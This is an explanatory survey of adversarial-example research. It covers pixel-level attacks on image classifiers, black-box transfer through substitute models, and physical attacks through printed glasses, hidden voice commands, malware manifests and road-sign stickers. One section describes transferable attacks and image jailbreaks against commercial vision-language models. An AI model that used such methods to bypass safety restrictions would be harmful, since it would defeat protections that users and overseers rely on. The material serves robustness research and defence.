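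Papernot and his co-authors ran the attack on 30,000 MNIST digits, aiming each at all nine wrong labels. It succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts, and the successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. Each example took less than a second to compute. Some target labels were much harder to produce than others, and 1 and 7 were the hardest. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them lowered the success rate to 64.7%.

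The changes were visible as specks, so the researchers checked whether people could still read the digits. Participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, identified 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly. They identified about 90% of the altered ones when the attack had changed fewer than 14.29% of the pixels, but only 71% when it had changed more. Most of the adversarial examples had well under 14.29% of their pixels changed.

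The search over pairs requires a lot of computation for large images. An Inception v3 input has 299 × 299 × 3 values, and Carlini and Wagner estimated in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that each step would take 2³⁶ operations, or about 69 billion. They therefore recorded the attack as failing on ImageNet.

### Stepping to the nearest boundary

DeepFool looks for the smallest change, usually in the L2 norm, that gives an image any other label, with no preset limit on the size of the change. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted to measure a network's robustness, and an attack that changes images more than necessary makes a network look more robust than it is.

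For a linear model with two answers, the solution is exact. The inputs with a score of zero form a flat boundary, and the shortest route to it runs at a right angle:

r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖₂²) · w,

where f(x) is the score and w is the list of weights. In the three-feature example, the squared length of w is 4 + 9 + 2.25 = 15.25, so r is about (−0.033, 0.049, −0.025), with an L2 norm of 0.064. The gradient-sign perturbation with a budget of 0.1 had an L2 norm of 0.173. Part of that difference comes from overshooting the boundary. A gradient-sign step that stopped exactly at the boundary would need ε = 0.038 and would have an L2 norm of 0.067. This is slightly longer than DeepFool's step, although DeepFool makes a larger change to the second feature. Each method gives the smallest change by its own measure.

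The boundaries between a neural network's labels are curved, so DeepFool approaches them in stages. It replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current point, calculates the distance to the approximate boundary with every other label, and steps to the nearest boundary. It repeats this until the label changes, typically within three steps. The researchers multiplied the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the image just over the boundary.

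For GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.19% of the image's, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per image, and the fast gradient sign method took 80. On the slowest CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds to find perturbations about as small as those from Szegedy's method, which took more than 50 seconds.

The comparison between DeepFool and the one-step method is somewhat unfair to the one-step method, which is a max-norm attack but is measured here in the L2 norm. The one-step method also uses one value of ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, whereas DeepFool adjusts the size of the perturbation for each image. When the researchers measured both attacks in the max norm, DeepFool's advantage on an MNIST network fell from a factor of 5 to 2.6.

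A weak attack can mislead people who use it to measure robustness. When a CIFAR-10 network was retrained on altered images, it became less robust at first and then more robust. DeepFool detected both changes, but the fast gradient sign method missed the initial drop and overestimated the later gain.

### Optimising the margin

In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner went back to Szegedy's approach of searching for the smallest change that produces a chosen label, and worked out why it had not performed better. Their L2 attack minimises

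‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′),

where x′ is the altered image, c is a constant that balances the two terms, and

f(x′) = max(max{Zᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z_t, −κ).

The Z values are the network's logits, the raw scores that its last step converts into probabilities. With κ set to 0, f measures how far the target label t's logit is below the highest logit among the other labels, and it becomes zero once the two are equal. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t's logit is higher than all the others by at least κ, which produces a more confident mistake.

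*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, identifies this f as the only difference from Szegedy's formula, which uses the cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy continues to reward greater confidence after the network has chosen the target label, whereas once f reaches zero, the search only makes the change smaller.

Carlini and Wagner chose f after testing seven candidates on MNIST. With random targets, cross-entropy always produced an adversarial example, but the changes were about 25% larger than with f. Three candidates based directly on probabilities succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time. The reason is that the target label's probability is almost flat near the original image, with a gradient of around 2⁻²⁰, but much steeper near the closest adversarial example, where the gradient is around 2⁻¹. A value of c large enough to move the search away from the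 original image is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end, and the size of the change has no influence on the search. The target's logit rises at a nearly constant rate over the same path, so a single value of c works throughout.

The attack uses a form of binary search to look for the smallest c that succeeds. In 70% of cases, the resulting change was within 5% of the best that any c could give, and in 98% it was within 30%.

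The pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after every step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, since the optimiser doesn't know that its last move was cut short. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel as

x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and searched over w. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every value of w gives a valid pixel. This change of variables let them use Adam, a fast general-purpose optimiser that has no built-in way to enforce limits.

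Carlini and Wagner also built L0 and max-norm attacks on the same idea as their L2 attack. The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel whose change contributes least, until the L2 attack can no longer find an adversarial example. The max-norm version penalises every change above a threshold and gradually lowers the threshold. Penalising the max norm directly works badly because the penalty affects only the largest change, and the search swings back and forth between two pixels.

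All three attacks succeeded on every image tested from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When any wrong label counted as success, the L2 attack changed images by an L2 distance of 1.36 on MNIST, compared with 2.11 for DeepFool, and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.85. DeepFool's perturbations were therefore well above the minimum size. When the target label was chosen at random on MNIST, the L0 attack changed 16 pixels on average, while two versions of the saliency-map attack changed 45 and 56.

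The new attack's advantage was much smaller in the max norm. With random targets on ImageNet, the one-step gradient-sign attack succeeded 2% of the time, while the iterative version succeeded 99% of the time. The iterative attack's average change was 0.01, compared with 0.006 for the new attack, and on CIFAR-10 the two were nearly equal. Most of the improvement in the max norm came from taking many steps, and the iterative attack was about ten times faster than the new one.

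Ordinary image files store only whole brightness levels, a limit that earlier researchers had mostly ignored. Carlini and Wagner rounded every altered image to whole levels and counted only those that still fooled the network. They reported that they could give an ImageNet picture any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. The average change was a little larger, about one and a half brightness levels for a random target label and two and a half for the least likely label, but changes of this size are also too small to see.

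Carlini and Wagner repeated an experiment in which Papernot and his co-authors had altered a completely black image to make a network classify it as each digit. In the original experiment, people could recognise the 0, 2, 3 and 5. With Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks, none of the digits was recognisable. The earlier images had looked like digits because the attack changed the black image more than necessary.

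The L2 and max-norm attacks were stronger than earlier ones but generally 10 to 100 times slower, although none took more than a few minutes per image. That delay matters little to an attacker altering one image, and it was acceptable for testing defences, which was the purpose of the work. The attacks immediately defeated defensive distillation, then one of the most promising defences.

### One perturbation for many images

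Every attack described so far computes a new perturbation for each image. In October 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single perturbation v that would change the label of most images (*Universal adversarial perturbations*). They required v to have a norm of at most a fixed value ξ and to change the labels of at least a chosen share of images.

The algorithm builds v out of DeepFool steps:

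1. Start with v = 0 and take a set of training images.
2. Add v to the next image. If the label has already changed, go on to another image.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that moves the image across a boundary, and add this change to v.
4. If v now exceeds ξ, pull it back to the nearest point within the limit.
5. Keep going through the set until v changes the chosen share of the labels.

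"Universal adversarial perturbations" used 10,000 training images to compute a single perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks, with a max-norm limit of 10 brightness levels. On 50,000 new images, the share of labels changed ranged across the networks from 77.8% for VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. The rate for GoogLeNet was 78.9%. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, one for every two ImageNet classes, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

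These rates count changed labels rather than errors. GoogLeNet already mislabels about 31% of ImageNet pictures, and changing the label on one of those also counts as a success. The result is still striking because v contains no information about the picture it is added to. An attacker can compute v in advance and then only has to add it to a picture.

The perturbations pushed most images towards a small number of "dominant" labels. The researchers suggested that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which would make them easy to reach from many different images. Shuffling the training images produced different universal perturbations for the same network, and these pointed in nearly unrelated directions. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, describes later methods that needed only a few images, and one that needed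 none.

### Comparing attacks and sharing code

By the end of 2016, a researcher testing a network could choose among attacks that answered different questions:

| Attack | What it keeps small | Cost | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign (2014) | Max norm, fixed budget | One gradient | Quick tests and training |
| Saliency map (2015) | Number of pixels | Under a second per digit, impractical on ImageNet | Inputs where only a few features can change |
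| DeepFool (2015) | L2 norm, minimised | Usually up to three steps | Measuring the distance to the nearest wrong label |
| Basic iterative (2016) | Max norm, fixed budget | One gradient per step, often 10 to 20 steps | A stronger attack within the same budget |
| Carlini–Wagner (2016) | L2 norm, minimised, with L0 and max-norm versions | Thousands of steps, up to a few minutes | Testing defences |
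| Universal perturbation (2016) | Max norm or L2 norm, fixed limit | Long computation once, then one addition per image | Attacking images not seen in advance |

A high score against an attack could mean that the network was robust or that somebody had programmed the attack badly. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) gave this ambiguity as the reason for cleverhans, a library of standard attack code that researchers were already using in 2016. Two teams that used it to report accuracy under the same attack ran the same code, although they had to supply their own test data. Version 2.1.0 included eleven attacks and adversarial training. The developers asked researchers to report the version number, the attack and all its settings, and promised to change the major version number whenever a bug fix changed published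 results.

Shared code was useful because small differences in implementation matter. The report prints the formula for the fast gradient sign method without the sign function, so anyone who programmed the method from that formula would get a different attack. Carlini and Wagner took their saliency-map attack from cleverhans and made it 50 times faster with slight changes.

The report went too far, however, in assuring researchers that a high score corresponded to a robust model. A correctly programmed attack can still be the wrong one for a particular network, or run with the wrong step size. Today's standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks from Croce and Hein. The RobustBench leaderboard uses it to rank models, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) describes it as widely accepted.

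## Could an attacker succeed without access to the model?

Most of these attacks need the model's gradients, which a company can keep secret by running the model on its own servers. But if an example computed on one model also fools another, which is called transfer, the attacker needs full access only to the first.

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer by testing the altered MNIST digits made for each of their six models on the other five. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%. The highest was between two linear classifiers that differed only in how heavily their training penalised large weights. In the opposite direction, with smaller perturbations, the rate was 11.7%.

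Some of these figures reflect no transfer. The most heavily penalised linear model misread 21.1% of the digits altered to fool one small neural network, but it also misread 21.2% of the same images unaltered. The evidence of transfer is clearer for the two ordinary neural networks, which made no errors on the original images. Most examples failed to transfer between them, but one network misread 20.3% of the digits altered to fool the other, and the rate in the opposite direction was 6.6%.

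These networks had learned from the same images, so they might have picked up the same quirks. To check, the team split the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Networks trained on one half misclassified 5.1% to 8.2% of the digits altered to fool a network trained on the other, compared with about 2% of unaltered test digits. The team then enlarged each perturbation from an average of about 0.06 to 0.1 without changing its direction. Error rates rose to between 22% and 50%, but stayed below 3% for random noise of the same size. An attacker who can make a larger change than the minimum therefore has a much better chance of fooling an unseen model.

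### Transfer between different kinds of model

Earlier studies of transfer had mostly involved at least one neural network. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (May 2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow compared five kinds of MNIST classifier: a neural network, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. A decision tree classifies an image by a series of yes-or-no tests on single pixels. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training image.

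The decision tree and the nearest-neighbour classifier have no useful gradient, so the team had to attack them differently. For the tree, they looked for a nearby branch that ended in a different label and changed only the pixels tested on the way there. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, they computed the perturbation on a smoothed version that has a gradient.

One experiment used five kinds of model, with five models of each kind trained on separate sets of 10,000 images. Adversarial examples made for one logistic regression model fooled the other logistic regression models more than 94% of the time. Among neural networks, the rate was at least 49%. Transfer was weaker within the other three kinds.

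Transfer between different kinds of model was often just as strong. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made against logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The tree was the easiest target, with error rates between 47.20% and 89.29% depending on which model the examples were made against. The neural network was the hardest, with error rates between 0.82% and 38.27%. A majority vote of all five models still misclassified up to 44.14%.

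The comparison is uneven, because the perturbations made for the tree were less than a tenth as large in total as most of the others. The remaining gradient-sign attacks used a budget of 0.25, which allows changes that are easy to see on a digit. Even so, the results meant that an attacker could succeed without knowing what kind of model he was attacking.

### Training a stand-in

The attacker still needs a model of his own, and training one normally takes thousands of labelled examples. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used the target itself as the source of labels. Their attack, first published in February 2016, has four stages:

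1. Collect a few typical inputs, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit, and record the label the target gives to each.
2. Train a stand-in, which they called a substitute model, on these inputs and labels.
3. Make a new input from each existing one, ask the target to label it, and retrain the stand-in on the larger collection. Repeat this several times.
4. Compute adversarial examples on the stand-in, using its gradients, and submit them to the target.

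The third stage keeps the number of queries manageable. If the target gave the input x the label y, and F_y is the stand-in's output for that label, the new input is

x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_y(x)),

with a step size λ of 0.1. This moves the image in a direction in which the stand-in's answer changes quickly, where the target's labels are likely to be most informative. When the team used random noise to choose the new inputs, the stand-in failed to learn. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds.

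Their first target was a neural network hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained networks on its customers' data. The team uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and 36 hours later received access to a classifier that was 94.97% accurate. They could not see its architecture or weights, and the service returned only labels.

They began the attack with 150 digits from the MNIST test set, which the target had not seen in training. The finished stand-in was only 81.20% accurate, yet the target misclassified 84.24% of the examples computed on it. The team then repeated the attack with 100 digits they had drawn themselves on a laptop trackpad. This stand-in was only 67.00% accurate, but the target still misclassified 78.72% of its examples. In a test on German traffic signs, with a target the team trained locally, the least accurate of three stand-ins produced examples that transferred about as well as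 the others' or better. The stand-in has to share the target's errors, but it doesn't have to be good at the task to do so.

When Papernot and colleagues tested nine stand-in architectures with a budget of 0.4, between 43.48% and 75.74% of the examples transferred, and the stand-in with the target's architecture did best. They also concluded that the stand-in's architecture made little difference, but these figures suggest that an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture could do worse.

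### Amazon, Google and what the tests proved

The May paper extended the attack to services run by Amazon and Google, which also trained models on uploaded data. The researchers again uploaded MNIST, and both services produced classifiers with an accuracy of about 92%. Starting from 100 test digits, they trained two stand-ins for each service, a neural network and a logistic regression model. The table gives the share of 10,000 altered digits that each service misread.

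| Queries | Amazon, neural network stand-in | Amazon, logistic regression stand-in | Google, neural network stand-in | Google, logistic regression stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

In later rounds, the 2,000-query version made new images from only a random sample of the existing ones, and it periodically reversed the direction of the step. Papernot and colleagues later found in Amazon's documentation that its service used logistic regression, which helps explain why the simpler stand-in did so well against it after 800 queries. They could not find out what Google used.

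The rates in the table, like those for MetaMind, come from an even larger budget of 0.3. But the size of the change does not explain the errors, because random noise of about the same overall size caused error rates of only 3.1% to 22.7% in Szegedy's experiments.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers had supplied the training data. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service in these tests, the Prediction API, was meant for training models on customers' own data. It was separate from Cloud Vision, an image classifier that Google had trained on its own large collection. The 2016 tests showed that an attacker could fool a hosted model without seeing its weights or knowing its type, but not that he could fool a company's own product, trained on data he had never seen.

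### Larger images and chosen labels

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, November 2016) tested such a product. It first measured transfer among five ImageNet networks (VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three versions of ResNet), using 100 photographs that all five classified correctly.

Untargeted examples transferred easily. When the team optimised images against one network, each of the other networks misclassified between 61% and 95% of them. The perturbations were large, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 brightness levels out of 255, compared with fewer than 2 in Szegedy's ImageNet examples. Changes of under 2 levels fooled the network they were made for but did not transfer well.

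Targeted examples almost never transferred. They produced the chosen label nearly every time on the original network, but at most 4% of the time on any other. Larger perturbations did not help.

Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image that fools several models at once is more likely to fool another. They therefore attacked four networks together and kept the fifth for testing. If p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities that the four networks assign to the chosen label, the attack minimises

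−log((p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄)/4).

The formula rewards a high average, so an image can score well without fooling all four networks. If three give the chosen label a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0, the average is still 0.74.

The fifth network now gave the chosen label in 11% to 46% of cases. The three ResNets were the easiest to fool and GoogLeNet was the hardest, perhaps because when the fifth network was a ResNet, two of the four networks under attack were also ResNets. Untargeted examples made this way almost always transferred. The fifth network classified at most 6% of them correctly, even though the perturbations were smaller than before, at about 17 levels.

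The team then submitted their images to Clarifai, a company that sold image recognition. They knew neither its training data nor its type of model, its labels differed from ImageNet's, and they did not query it to build a substitute model. Clarifai mislabeled most of the untargeted examples. It gave labels unrelated to the picture to 57% of the targeted examples made for VGG-16 alone and 76% of those made for four networks. It gave labels close to the chosen one less often, for 2% and 18% respectively. When the team altered a photograph of rose hips to look like a stupa, a Buddhist monument, Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

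The researchers judged by eye whether Clarifai's labels were right or close to the target, and they tested only 100 images of each type. But Clarifai's model was the company's own, so the main objection to the earlier tests doesn't apply to this one.

### Why secrecy was not enough

The 2016 attacks undermined three measures a company might use to protect its model: keeping the weights secret, returning only labels and limiting each customer's queries. Attackers got the gradients from a stand-in model, labels were enough to train it, and Papernot's team noted that colluding users could divide the queries among themselves. Liu's team didn't need to query the target until the images were ready. An attacker who works this way can practise in private, so the company has nothing to notice before the attack. A stand-in also works against some defences that only hide the target's gradient.

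This made adversarial examples a more realistic danger for deployed systems. In their December 2016 post, Papernot and Goodfellow gave the examples of a spammer trying to evade a filter and someone designing a web page to rank highly in a search engine. Neither would normally have the model's weights, but both can see how it responds.

Keeping a model secret still made attacks harder. A black-box attacker usually needed a larger perturbation and had less control over the wrong answer. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) described such an attacker as relying on guesswork that might still succeed. Later attackers reduced the guesswork by using the target's answers to guide the search directly, without a stand-in model. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists several such methods, some of which need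 only the target's labels.

### Large vision-language models

The main commercial systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in words. Most such models use an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers for the language model. The companies keep their weights secret, but anyone can download similar encoders and use them as stand-ins. The usual attack extends Liu's approach by altering a picture until several of these encoders represent it much as they would a different picture.

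In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues tested this in August 2026 on five recent commercial models, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its range. The attack succeeded about two-thirds of the time on average. An attempt counted as a success if another AI model judged the attacked model's descriptions of the altered picture and of the picture it was meant to be mistaken for to be sufficiently alike, a looser test than requiring two labels to match. Nie and colleagues report similar results for ten commercial models. When they halved the limit on pixel changes for six of these, the success rate fell from about four in five to just under half.

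Giving a model more time to reason does not reliably protect it from these attacks. Nie's team found that it sometimes made the attack more successful. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports successful attacks on commercial models with reasoning switched on. If the encoder has misrepresented the picture, the model may be reasoning from the wrong description.

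Attacks still transfer better between some models than others. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found commercial models harder to fool than open ones and attributed this to larger differences between the stand-in and the target. According to *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026), an attack that transfers well from one model to another may do poorly in the opposite direction, as in Szegedy's experiments.

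The attacker's goal also seems to make a large difference. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safety restrictions, which requires more than making it misdescribe a picture. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested more than 40 open models and found that images optimised to jailbreak one rarely worked on another. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) produced text jailbreaks that transferred between models from the same family. It proposes that text jailbreaks transfer because text is the language model's natural input, whereas an image acts more like a direct change to the model's internal activity, which can differ greatly between models.

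## Did the attacks work on cameras, microphones and products in use?

Most early attacks passed an altered file straight to the model. A car or a security camera takes its own pictures, so an attacker can change only what is in front of the lens. Printing, lighting and distance then distort the attacker's pattern before it reaches the network. In 2016, two teams tested attacks through a camera and a third tested them through a microphone. A fourth team attacked malware detectors, which meant altering a program without breaking it.

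### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and gave the cropped pictures to Inception v3. They took the photographs in ordinary indoor light, with the camera pointed roughly straight at the page. They used the network's weights to compute the perturbations, but did nothing to make them more likely to work after being photographed.

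The destruction rate measures how often printing and photographing an image undid the attack. It counts only images that the network classified correctly before the change and wrongly after it. The rate is the share of these that the network classified correctly again after they were printed and photographed. Each figure below comes from a sample of 102 images.

| Budget (brightness levels) | One-step attack | Basic iterative attack | Least-likely-class attack |
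|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

The one-step attack was the weakest on digital files but the strongest on photographs of printed images. With a budget of 16, it left accuracy at about 36% on both. The least-likely-class attack, with a budget of 8, reduced accuracy on the files to zero, but the network still classified 69.6% of the photographs correctly, not far below the 76.5% for photographs of clean images.

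Kurakin and his co-authors suggested that iterative attacks rely on subtle combinations of pixel values that printing and photography destroy. A second experiment, which used only images that had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence, supports this. The destruction rate for the basic iterative attack at a budget of 16 rose to 60%, while that of the one-step attack fell to 5.1%. In separate digital tests, changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on the perturbations, but blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the iterative ones.

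The printed images also fooled a phone app that used a different model. The team showed this with a few pictures and did not measure how often it worked.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with an iPhone 13 Pro and budgets of 2 to 16 levels. This time, printing destroyed the perturbations from both the one-step attack and PGD. Versions of the same attacks that accounted for printing and photography reduced accuracy to zero in many cases. The test used only six images, but it suggests that an attacker can't rely on an ordinary digital perturbation to survive printing.

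### Spectacle frames

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, presented at a conference in October 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues designed their attack to survive printing. They first fooled a face-recognition network by changing each pixel of a face by an average of 1.7 levels. However, printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels per pixel, enough to obscure such small changes. They therefore made large changes to a small area, a pair of spectacle frames covering about 6.5% of the picture.

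The team searched for one colour pattern that worked on a set of photographs of the wearer, and shifted the eyeglass frames slightly at each step so that the pattern would still work if the glasses moved. They also penalised abrupt colour changes, which cameras capture poorly, and colours the printer could not reproduce. They printed the result on glossy paper for about 22 cents and stuck it to real frames.

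Three of the researchers wore the frames to test them against two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. When they were only trying to avoid recognition, the frames worked in 80% to 100% of the photographs. The 80% came from a researcher who was the only person wearing glasses in the smaller network's training pictures. Ordinary-sized frames never stopped that network from recognising him, so he needed a pair that covered 10% of the picture.

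Impersonation was less reliable. Each researcher tried to pass for one randomly chosen person on each network. Two of the six attempts worked on every photograph, two on about 88% and two on about 16%. Operators of such systems often reject matches below a confidence threshold. With thresholds of 0.85 and 0.90 for the two networks, the first two attempts still worked every time, the middle two fell to 48% and 75%, and the last two never worked.

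The attacker in these tests knew the network's weights and had photographs of the wearer. The researchers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows and kept a neutral expression, so conditions were closer to those of an indoor door lock than a street camera. Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service, using only the results it returned. All four impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries each. However, the team had supplied the training pictures and altered image files rather than wearing the frames.

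### Voice commands that people could not understand

In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) attacked phones with sounds played through the air. Speech-recognition systems usually keep only a short list of acoustic features from each recording. The team extracted similar features from a spoken command and rebuilt a sound from them, which removed much of what a human listener relies on. They adjusted the process until the phone still accepted the command but they could no longer understand it themselves.

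One black-box attack targeted Google's speech recognition. The attacker needed a rough idea of the features such systems use and a way to test candidate sounds, but not the model itself. The researchers played three commands from a loudspeaker about three metres from an Android phone and an iPhone, with background noise. They paid people online to transcribe the recordings.

| Command | Phones: normal | Phones: distorted | People: normal | People: distorted |
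|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The last command was not hidden, because people understood the distorted version better than the normal one. The researchers had judged it unintelligible, and concluded that an attacker should ask outsiders to listen. The attack also had a short range, because the phones did not recognise speech from more than 3.5 metres away, but a loudspeaker in an office or a video playing near the phone could easily be that close.

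A white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source speech recogniser, produced sounds that were much harder to understand. The team shortened each speech sound to a few hundredths of a second, which reduces people's comprehension more than Sphinx's accuracy. To make the attack work through a loudspeaker, they repeatedly played the sound, recorded it and corrected for the difference between the two. One command took 32 hours to compute. Sphinx recognised it in 82 of 100 attempts, with the microphone half a metre from the speaker in a quiet room. People transcribed the white-box commands 377 times, and only one transcription had the right meaning.

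Sphinx used older statistical methods rather than a neural network, so this result is limited evidence about neural networks in particular. The sounds also fit only the broader definition of an adversarial example, which is any input designed to cause a mistake, because they were not made by slightly changing a harmless recording.

### Malware that still has to run

Deleting the wrong part of a program can break it, as with the PDF files in Biggio's 2013 experiments. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues adapted the saliency-map attack to this constraint in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016). They used DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. It describes each app by 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app asks to use the camera.

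The attack could only add features to an app's manifest, the file that declares the app's components and the permissions it requests. Each addition takes one line and doesn't change the program code. At each step, the attack added the feature that most raised the network's estimate that the app was harmless, up to 20 features in total.

Grosse and colleagues knew of no mature, publicly available malware detector that used a neural network, so they trained their own. Their preferred design was about 98% accurate and missed about 7% of malware. Across all the designs they attacked, between 35% and 84% of the malware that the network had previously caught got through, after an average of 10 to 18 additions. (Their text gives the lower end as 50%, but their table of results includes three networks below that.)

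The attacker had to know the network's weights. The detector also classified apps using only features from their files, without running them. Grosse and colleagues expected features gathered from a running program to be much harder to manipulate, and left that case for later work.

### The dispute over road signs

None of the camera tests in 2016 involved a moving vehicle. A car approaching a stop sign photographs it many times, from changing distances and angles. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this variation would defeat the attack.

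Lu and his co-authors attacked YOLO, a detector, which unlike a classifier has to find each object in a scene and draw a box around it as well as label it. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper, and allowed the one-step attack to change each pixel value by a large amount, up to 51 levels. From half a metre away, YOLO detected 29% of the signs altered by the iterative attack, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. From 1.5 metres, it detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones, so the perturbation made almost no difference.

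The team then attached larger printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The object detector YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. They reasoned that a car could ignore such errors by taking a majority vote over recent frames. They wrote that the subject might be reduced to "a curiosity with little practical impact" unless someone found examples that worked under most viewing conditions.

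The paper's evidence was weaker than its title. YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, which left little room to measure an attack's effect. Distance also did not always weaken the attacks. With one-step perturbations computed on a sign classifier instead, YOLO detected 47% of the altered signs at half a metre but only 7% at 1.5 metres, a much steeper fall than for unaltered signs. The main weakness was that the paper tested attacks that took no account of distance or angle.

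Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built the viewing conditions into the search. Instead of looking for a change that fools the network on one picture, they looked for one that works on average across many versions of it, some closer, some rotated, some darker or noisier. They called this Expectation Over Transformation. If t is one way of altering the view, x the original, x′ the adversarial version and y the label the attacker wants, the attack maximises

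the average over t of [log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))].

The first term rewards confidence in the wrong label. The second penalises visible differences d between the two versions as the camera would record them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions scores poorly on average because it fails in most views. Working across many views requires a larger change, which generally has to grow with the range of conditions.

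The network gave 1,000 altered ImageNet photographs the attackers' chosen wrong label 96.4% of the time on average, with each photograph tested under 1,000 random changes of view. Researchers also simulated solid objects from different viewpoints and 3D-printed two of them in colour. Inception v3 labelled a toy turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and "turtle" in only 2. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs and correctly in 10. These were white-box attacks on a classifier, but they showed that a change of viewpoint was not enough protection.

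Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) applied a similar idea to road signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They optimised the perturbation over simulated changes and real photographs of a sign from different positions. They confined it to black and white stickers that resembled graffiti and were meant to be visible but unremarkable.

One classifier labelled a stop sign with abstract stickers as "Speed Limit 45" in every test from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. The researchers then filmed the sign while driving towards it at up to 20 miles per hour, starting about 250 feet away. They checked every tenth frame, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of those. Against a second classifier, it succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the frames checked from the car.

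Eykholt and colleagues trained one classifier themselves and adapted the other from public code, so they knew the weights of both. They also cropped every picture to the sign by hand. With rougher, partly random crops, the classifiers gave the wrong label the attackers had chosen 60% to 70% of the time, and still gave some wrong label at least 90% of the time.

The dispute centred on the cropping. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues reported in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, detected the altered signs in Eykholt's own pictures and videos about as well as real ones. They argued that cropping an image closely and resizing it to a standard shape removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector draws its boxes less accurately, so the pattern reaches the detector's labelling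 stage in a slightly different position each time. They added that nobody needs a classifier for closely cropped road signs except as part of a detector.

This objection was sound, but it held for only about two months. In December, Lu and two of his co-authors fooled both detectors themselves. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017), reported that the attack needed large perturbations and also worked with physical objects. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended Eykholt's method, using posters or stickers to make a detector miss a real stop sign and other stickers to make it detect one that wasn't there. By mid-2018, it was clear that an attack could survive changing viewpoints and fool a detector, as long as the attacker accepted a visible change.

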